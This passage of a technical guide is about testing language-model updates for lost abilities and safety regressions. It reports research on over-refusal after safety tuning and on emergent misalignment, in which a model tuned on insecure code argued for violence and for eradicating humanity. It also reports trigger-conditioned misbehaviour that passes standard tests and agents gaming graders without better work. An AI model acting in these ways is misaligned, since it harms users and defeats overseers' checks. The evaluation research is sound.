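Over-refusal is a particular risk when an update is meant to improve safety. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), safety training made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B resist more than 90% of attacks, but it also raised their refusal rate on harmless prompts that looked toxic to above 20%. Alssum and colleagues compared several ways of protecting LLaMA2-7B when a tenth of the customer's data was harmful. The ranges below cover their three tasks.

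| Tuning method | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 76.7–86.9% | 0.9–1.3% |
| Lisa, which uses extra safety data | 1.2–6.6% | 8.5–23.5% |
| Learning without Forgetting, which penalises changes in the model's internal states | 2.1–4.3% | 1.4–3.0% |

The ordinarily tuned model looks best on over-refusal alone because it answers almost anything. The third row shows that a model can do well on both measures, but that result was fragile. In the mathematics experiment, unsafe answers under Learning without Forgetting jumped to 55.6% when the harmful share of the data rose from 10% to 20%.

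A developer also has to decide what counts as a failure on a harmful request. Refusal rates and harm rates can lead to different conclusions, because a model may respond to a dangerous question with safe general information. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) used both measures to score models tuned on Alpaca, and found that they complied more often than they gave harmful answers. Cao and colleagues sort answers into refusal, deflection (a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance and incoherent text. With these labels, a tester can distinguish a model that has become more tactful from one that has become dangerous.

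### Misbehaviour outside the trained subject

If a developer tunes a model on code, checking only whether its code is still secure is too narrow. In "Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment", published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and arguing for the eradication of humanity. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

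Emergent misalignment differs from weakened refusal because it can appear even when the user isn't asking for anything harmful. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the training set had 6,000 examples, and that the effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. The code's apparent purpose therefore mattered as well as the code itself, so the effect is hard to predict from the subject of the training data.

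Narrow tuning on other subjects also produces misaligned answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each tuned in one narrow domain, on 168 unrelated prompts, with eight answers per prompt from each model. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the financial model and 27.3% for the sports model.

Most later studies kept Betley's way of measuring the effect, with a small set of open questions and a single misalignment rate. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, examined what this can miss. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour:

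- abusive content
- hostility to humans
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- other dangerous content
- deception
- discrimination
- invented facts
- sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear

They tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. For nearly every dataset they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, to separate the effect of the bad answers from the effect of tuning in general. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they report the change as a share of the room the model had to get worse:

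$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}},$$

where *r* is the rate of bad answers. If deceptive answers rise from 60% to 72%, then $\Delta$ is 0.12/0.40, or 0.30.

They also put Betley's eight questions to the same 104 tuned models. Tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00, averaged over the eight models, although $\Delta$ for discrimination was 0.18. Tuning on wrong mathematics also produced a rate of 0.00, although $\Delta$ for deception was 0.31. The questions were still useful for detecting overall change, since their rates had a correlation of 0.84 with the average change across behaviours, but they were poor at identifying which behaviour had changed. Among pairs of tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

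Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, and language models graded the answers, so individual values are less certain than the overall pattern. One recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their tuning method reached too little of the model's unusual architecture, so this result may not mean that the model is resistant.

This is a reason to build an anchor set from open questions far from the subject of the update, and to score each behaviour separately. Domingues and colleagues drop any behaviour with fewer than 100 usable items because its rate would be too noisy, and the same minimum is reasonable here. Even a broad set can miss misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that three common remedies could make a model pass standard tests while it still misbehaved whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger.

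### How many prompts a rare failure takes

Many safety failures are rare, and a small test will usually miss them. If a model fails each prompt independently with probability *p*, the chance that it passes all *n* prompts is $(1-p)^n$. With 300 prompts, this chance is about 5% when *p* is 1%. Passing all 300 therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but is only weak evidence against lower ones. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would pass the whole test 74% of the time. If an update tripled its failure rate to 0.3%, the model would still pass 41% of the time.

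The rule of three approximates the upper limit on the failure rate as 3/*n* after *n* prompts with no failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no failure, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000. The largest of the eight public safety test sets Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts.

Comparing two versions takes more prompts than setting a limit for one. For failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a standard approximation for the number of prompts each version needs is

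$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The value 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Distinguishing a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.3% rate takes about 7,800 prompts per version, which would produce about 8 failures from one version and 23 from the other on average. With 300 prompts per version, the averages would be 0.3 and 0.9, so each version would usually produce no failures or one.

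These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but many test sets contain families of similar prompts, which a model tends to pass or fail together. For families of *m* prompts with a correlation of $\rho$ within each family, Kaur divides the number of prompts by $1+(m-1)\rho$. If 300 prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they count as about 158 independent prompts, and passing all 300 rules out only failure rates above roughly 2%.

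Testers can also ask the same question many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it picked the most likely token at every step, which produces a single fixed answer. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request from the same model, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the corresponding figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. A test with one fixed answer per prompt is easy to repeat, but an update could make harmful answers ten times as likely without changing any of the fixed answers.

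Sampling several answers to each prompt doesn't replace testing a variety of prompts, and a report should state whether it counts failures by prompt or by answer. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported failures on 4 of 328 prompts after sampling five answers to each. The failure rate per answer matters because users receive individual answers, but it can't be calculated from those numbers.

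Drawing 10,000 answers per prompt takes too much computation to repeat after every update. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling so that they need fewer answers. They alter the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, draw answers from the copy, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the real model was to give it, relative to the copy. If the copy gives an answer 100 times as often as the real model does, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and a tester would have to build a new altered copy for each version.

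Harder prompts can also make a small test more informative. Kaur calculates that one attack campaign with a 90% chance of success against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against a safe one provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a failure rate of 0.1%. The evidence comes from the gap between the two chances, so an attack that works on every model is useless for testing an update.

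### Whether to tolerate any loss

A developer can reasonably accept a small fall in one skill in return for a gain elsewhere. Safety failures are more serious, since even one answer that helps someone build a weapon could do great harm. Still, a rule that rejects any increase in safety failures would reject many updates that changed nothing. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of failing each of 300 prompts. If a tester runs it twice without updating it, the second run will contain more failures than the first about 42% of the time. Making the model give the same answer to a prompt every time would remove this noise, but would also hide the rare failures that Angell and colleagues found.

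A test also cannot confirm that a failure rate is exactly zero or has not risen at all. It can only put an upper limit on the rate or the rise, so the developer has to choose that limit. Kaur ties the amount of evidence needed to how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. The tester then needs 915 prompts without a failure to favour an acceptable rate of 0.5% over an unacceptable 1%. For rates ten times lower the number is 9,204, and for rates a hundred times lower it is 92,097. If the tester cannot run that many prompts, a test without failures should not be the main evidence of safety.

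A workable compromise is to treat severe failures and overall rates differently. For the most dangerous requests, a single confirmed harmful answer should stop an update until someone has examined it, because it proves the model can produce one. The overall rates of refusal and over-refusal can each have a small tolerance, which the developer sets before seeing the results. Each rate also needs a limit that doesn't move with the baseline. Otherwise a tolerance of half a point per update could let a rate worsen by five points over ten updates, with every update passing.

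When a severe failure appears, the tester should run the same prompt on the baseline many times. If the baseline also sometimes gives the harmful answer, the update may not have caused the problem, and keeping the old version would not solve it.

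## Keeping the grader fixed

Language models graded most of the answers in the safety experiments above. If a grader's standard changes between the two tests, the scores can fall even when the tested model has forgotten nothing. A fair comparison therefore requires asking the same questions in the same way and scoring the answers by the same standard.

### Settings that can fake a regression

Each change in this table can lower the score of a model that has not changed at all.

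| Change between the two tests | Why the score can fall |
|---|---|
| A different prompt template | The model misreads the task, for example because a marker that ends the user's turn is missing |
| A higher temperature | The model picks its less likely answers more often |
| A lower token limit | Long answers stop before they reach the result |
| A stricter rule for extracting the answer | The program overlooks correct answers in an unexpected form |
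| A new version of the grader | It gives lower marks to the same answers |
| New instructions for the grader | It applies a different standard |

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. Suppose a model gives the correct letter a 60% probability on each of 100 multiple-choice questions. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely letter, so it gets all 100 right. At temperature 1 it picks each letter according to its probability and gets about 60 right. For CapTrack, Thede and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and used the same software and numerical precision for every version. Safety checks that look for rare failures need some randomness, but the amount has to stay the same from version to version.

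A token limit or an extraction rule can also distort scores even if it stays the same. If an update makes a model write longer explanations, more of its answers will be cut off at the limit. If the model starts to write "the second option" where it used to write "B", a program that looks for a letter will find nothing. When an answer isn't in the expected form, CapTrack passes it to a language model, which decides only whether it matches the answer key. Testers should also count the answers that were cut off or unreadable. If 15 more of 500 answers are unreadable after an update, that alone can lower the score by three percentage points.

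The grader's instructions can matter as much as the grader itself. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro score about 1,500 answers from AI assistants, then score them again with instructions to give the top mark only to flawless work and to choose the lower mark when unsure. On a scale from 0 to 1, average helpfulness fell by 0.15 and average correctness by 0.12. On about 1,500 summaries of Reddit posts, average overall quality fell by 0.23, and only 26% of the individual scores stayed the same. The old and new scores for the summaries still had a correlation of 0.84, so the stricter instructions lowered scores overall but mostly preserved the ranking of the summaries.

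Recording the grader's version name may not be enough if another company runs the grader. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used one dated version of GPT-4o as a grader in May and again in June. In the first eight runs, the grader's preferences strongly affected another model's behaviour, but the next eight runs showed no effect. Liu attributes the change to an unannounced update. However, Liu reached GPT-4o through a reseller, and the effect returned in a later June test through a different service, so the cause is unclear. A tester can avoid this uncertainty by choosing a grader with downloadable weights and storing a copy, along with its instructions and settings.

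### Programs, people and language models as graders

A program is the easiest grader to keep fixed. It can compare a number with the answer key or run the model's code against tests, and it will score the same answer the same way every time as long as the software it depends on stays the same. It cannot easily determine whether an explanation is complete, or whether a model has refused a request or only added a warning. People can, but they are too slow and expensive to grade thousands of answers after every update. It is often better to have them label a small set of answers once, which the team can then use to check other graders.

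Language models can grade free text quickly, but they need narrow questions. CapTrack uses a language model for 14 of its 52 measures. To measure how much of an answer a source supports, it splits the answer into claims and has the grader judge each claim without seeing the rest. A program then calculates the score. For refusals, the grader chooses from a fixed list of labels. CapTrack hides from the grader which model wrote the answer and whether that model had been tuned. This reduces how much the grader's bias toward certain styles can affect the score.

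To choose the grader, Thede and colleagues gave ten language models the same answers to score, 100 from each benchmark that needed a grader. GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated strongly with those of much more expensive models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the team used GPT-4o-mini throughout. They then used several of the graders to recalculate the changes caused by tuning. On average, the results for the same change had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points across graders.

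This is small compared with how much the changes themselves varied between models and tuning methods. However, it is about as large as the 1% change that separates no loss from a minor loss on CapTrack's scale, so a different grader could move a borderline result into another category. Each grader in this comparison scored both the original and the tuned model. Because graders also differ in the absolute scores they give, the result does not justify switching graders between the two tests.

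### Why a model in training should not grade itself

When a model grades its own answers, every update also changes the grader. Suppose an update makes a model forget that 1900 was not a leap year. It will give the wrong answer and mark it as correct, so its grades will not show the loss.

The damage is worse when the grades also decide what the model learns next. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested this in a simulated online shop with a Qwen3 model of 0.6 billion weights. The model attempted 30 shopping tasks each day, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Every morning it took a test on 50 other tasks. The shop's own scoring program graded this test, so the judge could affect the scores only through the training. The model scored about 13 out of 100 at the start, and these were its average scores later:

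| Who chose the training examples | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| A judge that knew the true outcome | 62 | 63 |
| The model itself | 55 | 27 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user's reaction | 45 | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | – | 14 |

All nine completed runs in which the model judged itself scored lower on day 14 than on day 7. Kongsilp also made five runs, each a year long, of the version that received the user's reaction. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5, while a single run with the true outcome ended at 61. The self-judging models could also retry failed tasks and trained on pairs of good and bad attempts, so the difference may not come from the grader alone. The models were also very small, and a larger one might judge itself better.

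Kongsilp next gave the judging to a separate, frozen model that read only the user's request and reaction. Its accuracy on 302 recorded reactions was 82.6% at the start and 82.8% two weeks later. After 14 days the shopping model averaged 40 with this judge and 16 when it judged itself. With only five runs each, the gap could be due to chance.

A frozen judge keeps making the same mistakes. When Kongsilp made the simulated users behave more like people, some of them thanked the model warmly for a failed attempt and left. The second version of the judge counted this as success. In three of five runs, the model trained on such failures on the first night, and its score dropped to between 0 and 3 and stayed there. A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of the five runs with this version scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but had fallen to between 9 and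 22 by day 60. Few of the examples it accepted were failures, but it accepted only about two a day, compared with 20 for the judge that had access to the outcome. Kongsilp does not know whether this scarcity caused the decline.

A reference evaluator has to be separate from the model in training, stay unchanged, and agree with known answers. A frozen copy of the baseline would stay unchanged, but it might give higher scores to its own style and mark down an updated model for writing differently.

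### Separating a change in the model from a change in the grader

If the grader may have changed, a tester can have it score the baseline's saved answers again. Suppose the baseline's answers averaged 0.80 when the tester first graded them, and the updated model's answers now average 0.71. The current grader gives the baseline's old answers only 0.73. The fall of 0.09 then splits into two parts:

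$$0.71-0.80=\underbrace{(0.71-0.73)}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{(0.73-0.80)}_{\text{grader}}=-0.02-0.07.$$

Most of the apparent regression was grader drift. The split between drift and real regression is less reliable if the grader's new standard affects the two models differently, for example if the grader now scores long answers lower and only the updated model writes them.

Li developed a method for a harder case, in which a company continuously monitors a product while users send new questions. A cheap grader scores every answer, and a stronger one scores a sample of them. An alarm goes off when the scores fall, but the cause could be a change in either the product or the strong grader. A second alarm is based on how the strong grader scores 200 answers that people have already scored. These answers and their human scores never change, so a worse product cannot affect this alarm.

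After every five new answers, the system picks one of the 200 at random and the current grader scores it again. If the grader's score is $y$ and the human score is $h$, both between 0 and 1, the gap statistic is

$$\tilde g=\frac{y-h+1}{2}.$$

Adding 1 and halving puts the gap on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means perfect agreement. If people scored an answer 0.75 and the grader originally scored it 0.65, the statistic is 0.45. If a stricter version of the grader scores it 0.50, the statistic falls to 0.375. Before monitoring starts, Li averages the statistic over all 200 answers to get the normal value, $\tilde q_0$.

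A single low score means little, so the method accumulates evidence in the way a gambler accumulates money. The gambler starts with one unit and keeps betting that the next gap will be below normal. After $n$ bets the gambler has

$$W_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1+\lambda_i(\tilde q_0-\tilde g_i)\right),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier gaps. If the grader has not changed, the bets are fair and the gambler gains nothing on average. The chance of ever reaching 100 units is then at most 1%, however long the betting goes on. If the grader has become stricter, the money tends to grow. With $\lambda=1.5$ and every gap at 0.375 instead of 0.45, each bet multiplies the money by 1.1125, and it passes 100 units after 44 bets, or 220 new answers. Real gaps vary, which slows this down.

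Li runs ten of these bets at once, one for stricter and one for more lenient scoring on each of five qualities such as helpfulness. The alarm goes off when any bet reaches 100 units, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%. An ordinary significance test repeated after every new score lacks this protection. In Li's comparison, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting method.

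The two alarms lead to one of three verdicts:

| Alarm for falling product scores | Alarm for a changed grader | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No change |
| Yes | No, or too late | The product changed |
| Yes or no | Yes, in time | The grader changed |

"In time" means before the first alarm or within a set number of new answers after it, which Li calls the guard window. The wait is necessary because a stricter grader also lowers the product's scores and may set off the product alarm first. A wider window delays the verdict when the product is at fault.

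Li tested the method on two real changes to a grader. Each run had 1,200 answers, and the grader changed after the first 300. One change was a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most scores slightly. The method detected the switch in all 60 runs, typically about 500 answers after it happened. On the Reddit summaries, with the same settings, it detected the switch in 50 of 60 runs and raised no alarm in the others. It never attributed the change to the product, but this was a weak test because a more lenient grader cannot set off an alarm for falling scores. A more lenient grader can, however, hide a real regression.

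The stricter instructions were a harder test because they lowered the product's scores. Li did 120 runs with them on each dataset. The table shows how often the method wrongly attributed the lower scores to the product. For the assistant answers, it also shows the method's cost as a share of the cost of having the strong grader score everything.

| Guard window | Errors on assistant answers | Errors on summaries | Cost |
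|---|---|---|---|
| 50 answers | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 | 0.64 |
| 150 answers | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 | 0.66–0.67 |
| 300 answers | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 0.68–0.71 |

With the widest window, the method correctly attributed the change in scores to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on the assistant answers. It did better on the summaries because the new instructions had lowered those scores more, and a larger shift produces evidence faster. Li's abstract reports 240 perfect runs on the summaries, but the results list 120. The abstract also gives the cost as 0.64, which is the figure for the narrowest window. None of the cost figures includes the human scores.

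In half of the 120 runs, the product had also got worse. Li still counts "the grader changed" as the correct verdict in those runs, reasoning that nobody can trust the product's scores until the team has dealt with the grader. The team would then still have to look for the real regression. When only the product had changed, the method identified this in 41 of 60 runs on the assistant answers and missed it in 17.

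The number of human-scored answers also matters. With 50 of them and a repeat score after every 20 new answers, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which Li had artificially made the grader harsher. Even 200 human-scored answers may be too few to detect a grader that has changed on only one subject, such as code, because the method pools all subjects.

The procedure can be simpler for an anchor set, because the team runs the test at each update. The team can have the grader score all the human-labelled answers just before it scores the new model. If those scores have changed, the team should fix or restore the grader before looking at the model's results.

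### Human standards change too

Li's method assumes that the old human scores remain a good standard, which becomes less certain over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Voters can prefer one answer, call a tie, or say that both are bad. All the votes studied were on pairs of models whose versions never changed.

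For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes (17.1% on average overall) rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise remained when the researchers accounted for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty. It also appeared among votes from the same network address, so changes in who was voting cannot fully explain it. People who started voting later were harsher from their first vote. It is impossible to tell from the data whether people expected more or had become better at noticing mistakes.

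Eighteen of the unchanged models had enough votes for a separate analysis, and 17 of them seemed to get significantly worse. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not include that model, and subtracted it from the model's own change. This reduced the average rise in these votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, and only three models still had a significant upward trend. Most of the apparent decline therefore came from a change in the voters that affected all the models.

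A team that uses human graders could easily mistake such a change for forgetting. If people grade the baseline in January and the updated model in June, a rise of 1.71 points a month would add about 8.6 points to the rejection rate of an unchanged model. Comparisons were more stable than absolute verdicts. In 2024, when voters did choose between two answers, they picked the stronger model just as often at the end of the period as at the start. The safest approach is to have the same people grade old and new answers in one session, in random order and without knowing which is which. If that is impossible, Chen and colleagues recommend including fixed reference models in every round of grading, and note that fixed pairs of prompts and answers would be even stricter.

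### Replacing a grader that has become too weak

If a model improves until a fixed grader gives nearly every answer full marks, the team can no longer use the scores to distinguish a good version from a slightly worse one. The team then needs a better grader, and has to avoid mistaking any shift in scores caused by the switch for a change in the model.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and a search keeps the more successful versions. The graders also improve, but they change only at fixed checkpoints. Between checkpoints, one frozen grader scores all the agents that depend on it. At a checkpoint, the system tests the current grader and its possible replacements on examples with known answers, such as mathematical proofs that people have marked.

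A new grader replaces the current one only if it scores higher on a cautious estimate of accuracy. For a grader that has been right $S$ times and wrong $F$ times, the estimate is a low quantile, such as the 5th percentile, of a Beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+F$. The grader's true accuracy is probably above this value. A grader that was right on 80 of 100 examples gets about 0.73, while one that was right on 9 of 10 gets about 0.64. The second was right more often, but ten examples are too few to justify switching to it.

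After a switch, the system deletes every score that depended on the old grader and keeps scores from other sources, such as running the agents' code. In a control experiment, Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, and the ranking of the agents hardly changed after a switch (the correlation between the old and new rankings stayed at 0.90 or above) because the old grader's scores outweighed the new one's.

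Deleting scores means that each switch requires a lot of rescoring, so the checkpoints become rarer as the search goes on. If each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, a search with 1,000 evaluations needs at most about 2,000 repeat scores in total, compared with about 500,000 if everything were scored again after each evaluation. The system saves the agents' outputs, so the new grader can score them without running the agents again.

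A team with an anchor set can follow the same procedure on a smaller scale. It should have the new grader score both the baseline's saved answers and the updated model's answers, and compare only scores from the same grader. It can archive the old scores, as long as nobody plots them on the same line as the new ones. For the first update after the switch, the team can also report both graders' results so readers can see which changes depend on the grader.

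The known answers need protection too. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) automatically built graders from small programs that each detect one kind of flaw, and selected them for agreement with ten reference examples. They checked the result on known answers that the selection never used. When they removed the safeguards based on known answers, the process produced a grader that detected nothing useful. Even with the safeguards, AI agents found ways to satisfy the grading rules for written reports without writing better ones. An independent grader revealed this, and adding one more detector fixed it.

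Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that tying every replacement grader to known answers keeps the standard from drifting but also limits the evaluation to what those answers can measure. One grader, which reviewed scientific papers, accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The known answers, which were real decisions to accept or reject papers, did not penalise this. The researchers added a reward for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous grader had accepted. The resulting grader accepted both kinds at similar rates, but it agreed with the known decisions less often than the most accurate grader did.

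Kongsilp's third judge had a similar problem. Kongsilp first tested it on 2,622 recorded reactions from the online shop. It misclassified 1.0% of the polite complaints and give-ups as successes, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. Kongsilp then used it in a simulated customer-service centre, where customers could not see whether the model had changed their booking or order. The judge classified their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures, because the earlier test had checked only whether it interpreted customers' reactions correctly.

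## Measuring the drop and testing whether it is real

Suppose an anchor task has 1,000 questions with four options each. The baseline gets 800 right and the updated model gets 775 right, so the score has fallen by 2.5 percentage points. The team used the same prompts, settings and grader for both models, but it still needs to find out how many answers changed and whether the fall could be due to chance.

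### What the average hides

Comparing the answers question by question gives these counts:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 730 | 70 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 45 | 155 | 200 |
| Total | 775 | 225 | 1,000 |

The model lost 70 items and gained 45. Its score would have fallen by the same 2.5 points if it had lost 25 and gained none, or lost 150 and gained 125. These three updates would be very different for someone who relies on the model for particular kinds of question.

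Harmon and colleagues therefore measure losses and gains separately. For each of $N$ questions, let $a_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=1,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=0\},\qquad BT=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=0,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=1\}.$$

Here forgetting $F$ is 7.0% and backward transfer $BT$ is 4.5%. This $BT$ includes only gains, unlike Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's backward transfer, which combined losses and gains in one number.

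Some of the lost items may be lucky guesses that came out wrong the second time. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the $k$ options at random. With four options, a random guess is wrong three times for every time it is right, so the baseline's 200 wrong answers imply about 67 lucky ones. The baseline then knew about 733 answers, which is the most it could forget. To estimate how many items changed from right to wrong by luck, they multiply the share of lucky answers before the update by the share of wrong answers after it:

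$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{\text{post}})=\frac{0.2}{3}\times 0.225=0.015,$$

where $\bar a$ is the average score. Corrected forgetting is $\max(F-F_{\text{chance}},0)$, or 5.5%. The correction for gains works out to the same 1.5%, which leaves a corrected gain of 3.0%. Because the formula takes the same amount from both, the difference between them is still 2.5 points.

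This correction may be too small. It gives every question the average 22.5% chance of being wrong after the update, including those on which the baseline guessed. If the model still doesn't know those answers and guesses again, its chance of being wrong is 75%, and about 50 of the 70 lost items could be due to luck. But about 50 gained items would then be due to luck too, more than the 45 that appeared. As a check, Harmon and colleagues ran each test with at least three random seeds and counted an item as lost only if two seeds agreed both before and after training. This stricter measure correlated strongly with the corrected one across their tests. The correction is therefore a reasonable guide to where losses are larger or smaller, but the exact percentages are less certain.

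### Where models lost items

Harmon and colleagues applied these measures to nearly 30 pairs of models, each consisting of a model before and after some further training. They used eighteen public benchmarks, which they divided into almost 100 smaller tests and grouped by subject. They call corrected forgetting below 10% low and above 20% high. These are six of the updated models:

| Updated model | Further training | Lost | Gained | Subject with the largest loss |
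|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct (14B) | Following instructions | 8.0% | 8.9% | Knowledge, 23.4% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (8B) | Following instructions | 10.8% | 11.4% | Culture, 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5 Math (7B) | Mathematical text | 12.9% | 6.3% | Liberal arts, 20.0% |
| QwQ (32B) | Reasoning | 5.4% | 10.3% | Culture, 15.7% |
| LIMO v1 (32B) | Reasoning, with little data | 2.6% | 6.2% | Language, 3.8% |
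| OpenMath2 (8B) | Mathematics, with much data | 28.8% | 4.2% | Culture, 49.9% |

The two models in the first two rows each lost about a tenth of all the items even though their overall scores rose by less than a point, so an average can hide a lot of forgetting. Training on a narrow subject generally caused more forgetting than training on a mixture, and larger models tended to forget less.

The subject labels are broader than the tasks they cover. The culture group contains only two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations, and the knowledge group includes a task on counting objects. The prompts also differed within some pairs. Harmon and colleagues gave untuned models a few worked examples, because without them these models often answered in an unusable format, and gave instruction-tuned models only a direct instruction. This made it possible to measure each model's ability,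 but the different prompts may account for some of the measured changes.

The same pattern appears in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, where six models were trained further on newer web text. On true-or-false questions about events before the model's original training ended, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.3 points lower, but it had lost 8.5% of the items and gained 8.2%. OLMo2-7B improved by 16.7 points and still lost 9.3%. Across 191 comparisons with different models and training settings, losses were roughly 2.5 points plus 0.6 times the gains, so models that gained more also tended to lose more. Guessing could account for part of this link, because the figures aren't corrected for it and two independent sets of random true-or-false answers would produce 25% losses and 25% gains.

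### Measuring the loss on old text

If a model's probability for the correct option falls from 90% to 60%, that option is still the most likely one, and the score stays the same. The measure that Jin and Ren use, the rise in prediction loss on old text, does register such changes. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\Delta\ell=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log p_{\text{before}}(w_t)-\log p_{\text{after}}(w_t)\right],$$

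where $p(w_t)$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

*Replay on Demand* reports this measure alongside task scores for a Nemotron model trained further on legal text. When old text made up a fixed 10% of the training data, the loss on general text rose by 0.125, meaning the probability of the correct next token fell by about 12% on average. Task scores fell by 6.7 points. When the training program instead chose old text according to what the model was forgetting, the loss rose by 0.071 and task scores fell by 4.9 points. The second method looks better on both measures, but it reduced the rise in loss by 43% and the drop in task scores by only 27%.

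The two measures agreed less well for Qwen3.5. Its original training data are not public, so the researchers used Nemotron's instead. Their method reduced the rise in loss on that text from 0.075 to 0.031 for the 9-billion-weight model, but its advantage on tasks was smaller. They think the substitute text was a poorer match for the Qwen abilities they were testing. A team that adapts someone else's model will usually lack the original training data too.

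Loss on individual texts can also show which material a model forgets easily. Jin and Ren trained OLMo-7B and its instruction-tuned version on one new task at a time. They approximated the rise in loss on each old example as the product of one number for the new task and one number for the example. This explained 65% of the variation for OLMo-7B and 74% for the instruction-tuned version, so some examples are vulnerable to almost any update. There were exceptions, however. For example, the instruction-tuned model forgot examples from the WizardLM and Open-Orca collections almost only after training on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. An example that a model has retained through many updates may therefore still be useful for detecting a loss in the next one.

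### Could chance explain the fall?

Most of the 1,000 questions say nothing about which version is better, because both versions got them right or both got them wrong. Only the 115 changed items matter. If the update had no effect on overall accuracy, each of these would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a coin. On average 57.5 of them would be losses, with a standard deviation of 5.4. The 70 actual losses are 2.33 standard deviations above that average. In general, for $b$ lost and $c$ gained items,

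$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{70-45}{\sqrt{115}}\approx 2.33.$$

This is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It gives a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that if the update had made no difference to accuracy, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about one time in 50. Calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly gives about 0.025. Both values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the fall is statistically significant.

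A common mistake is to treat the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{1000}+\frac{0.775\times0.225}{1000}}\approx 1.83\text{ points},$$

which gives $z\approx1.37$ and a p-value of about 0.17. The team would conclude that it had no evidence of a drop. The paired standard error is only 1.07 points, because a question that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 0.4 to 4.6 points, so the result is compatible with a trivial loss as well as a serious one.

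Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use McNemar's test to find damage from compression, which stores a model's numbers with less precision to make it cheaper to run. They tested versions of Llama-3.1 8B on 25,282 questions:
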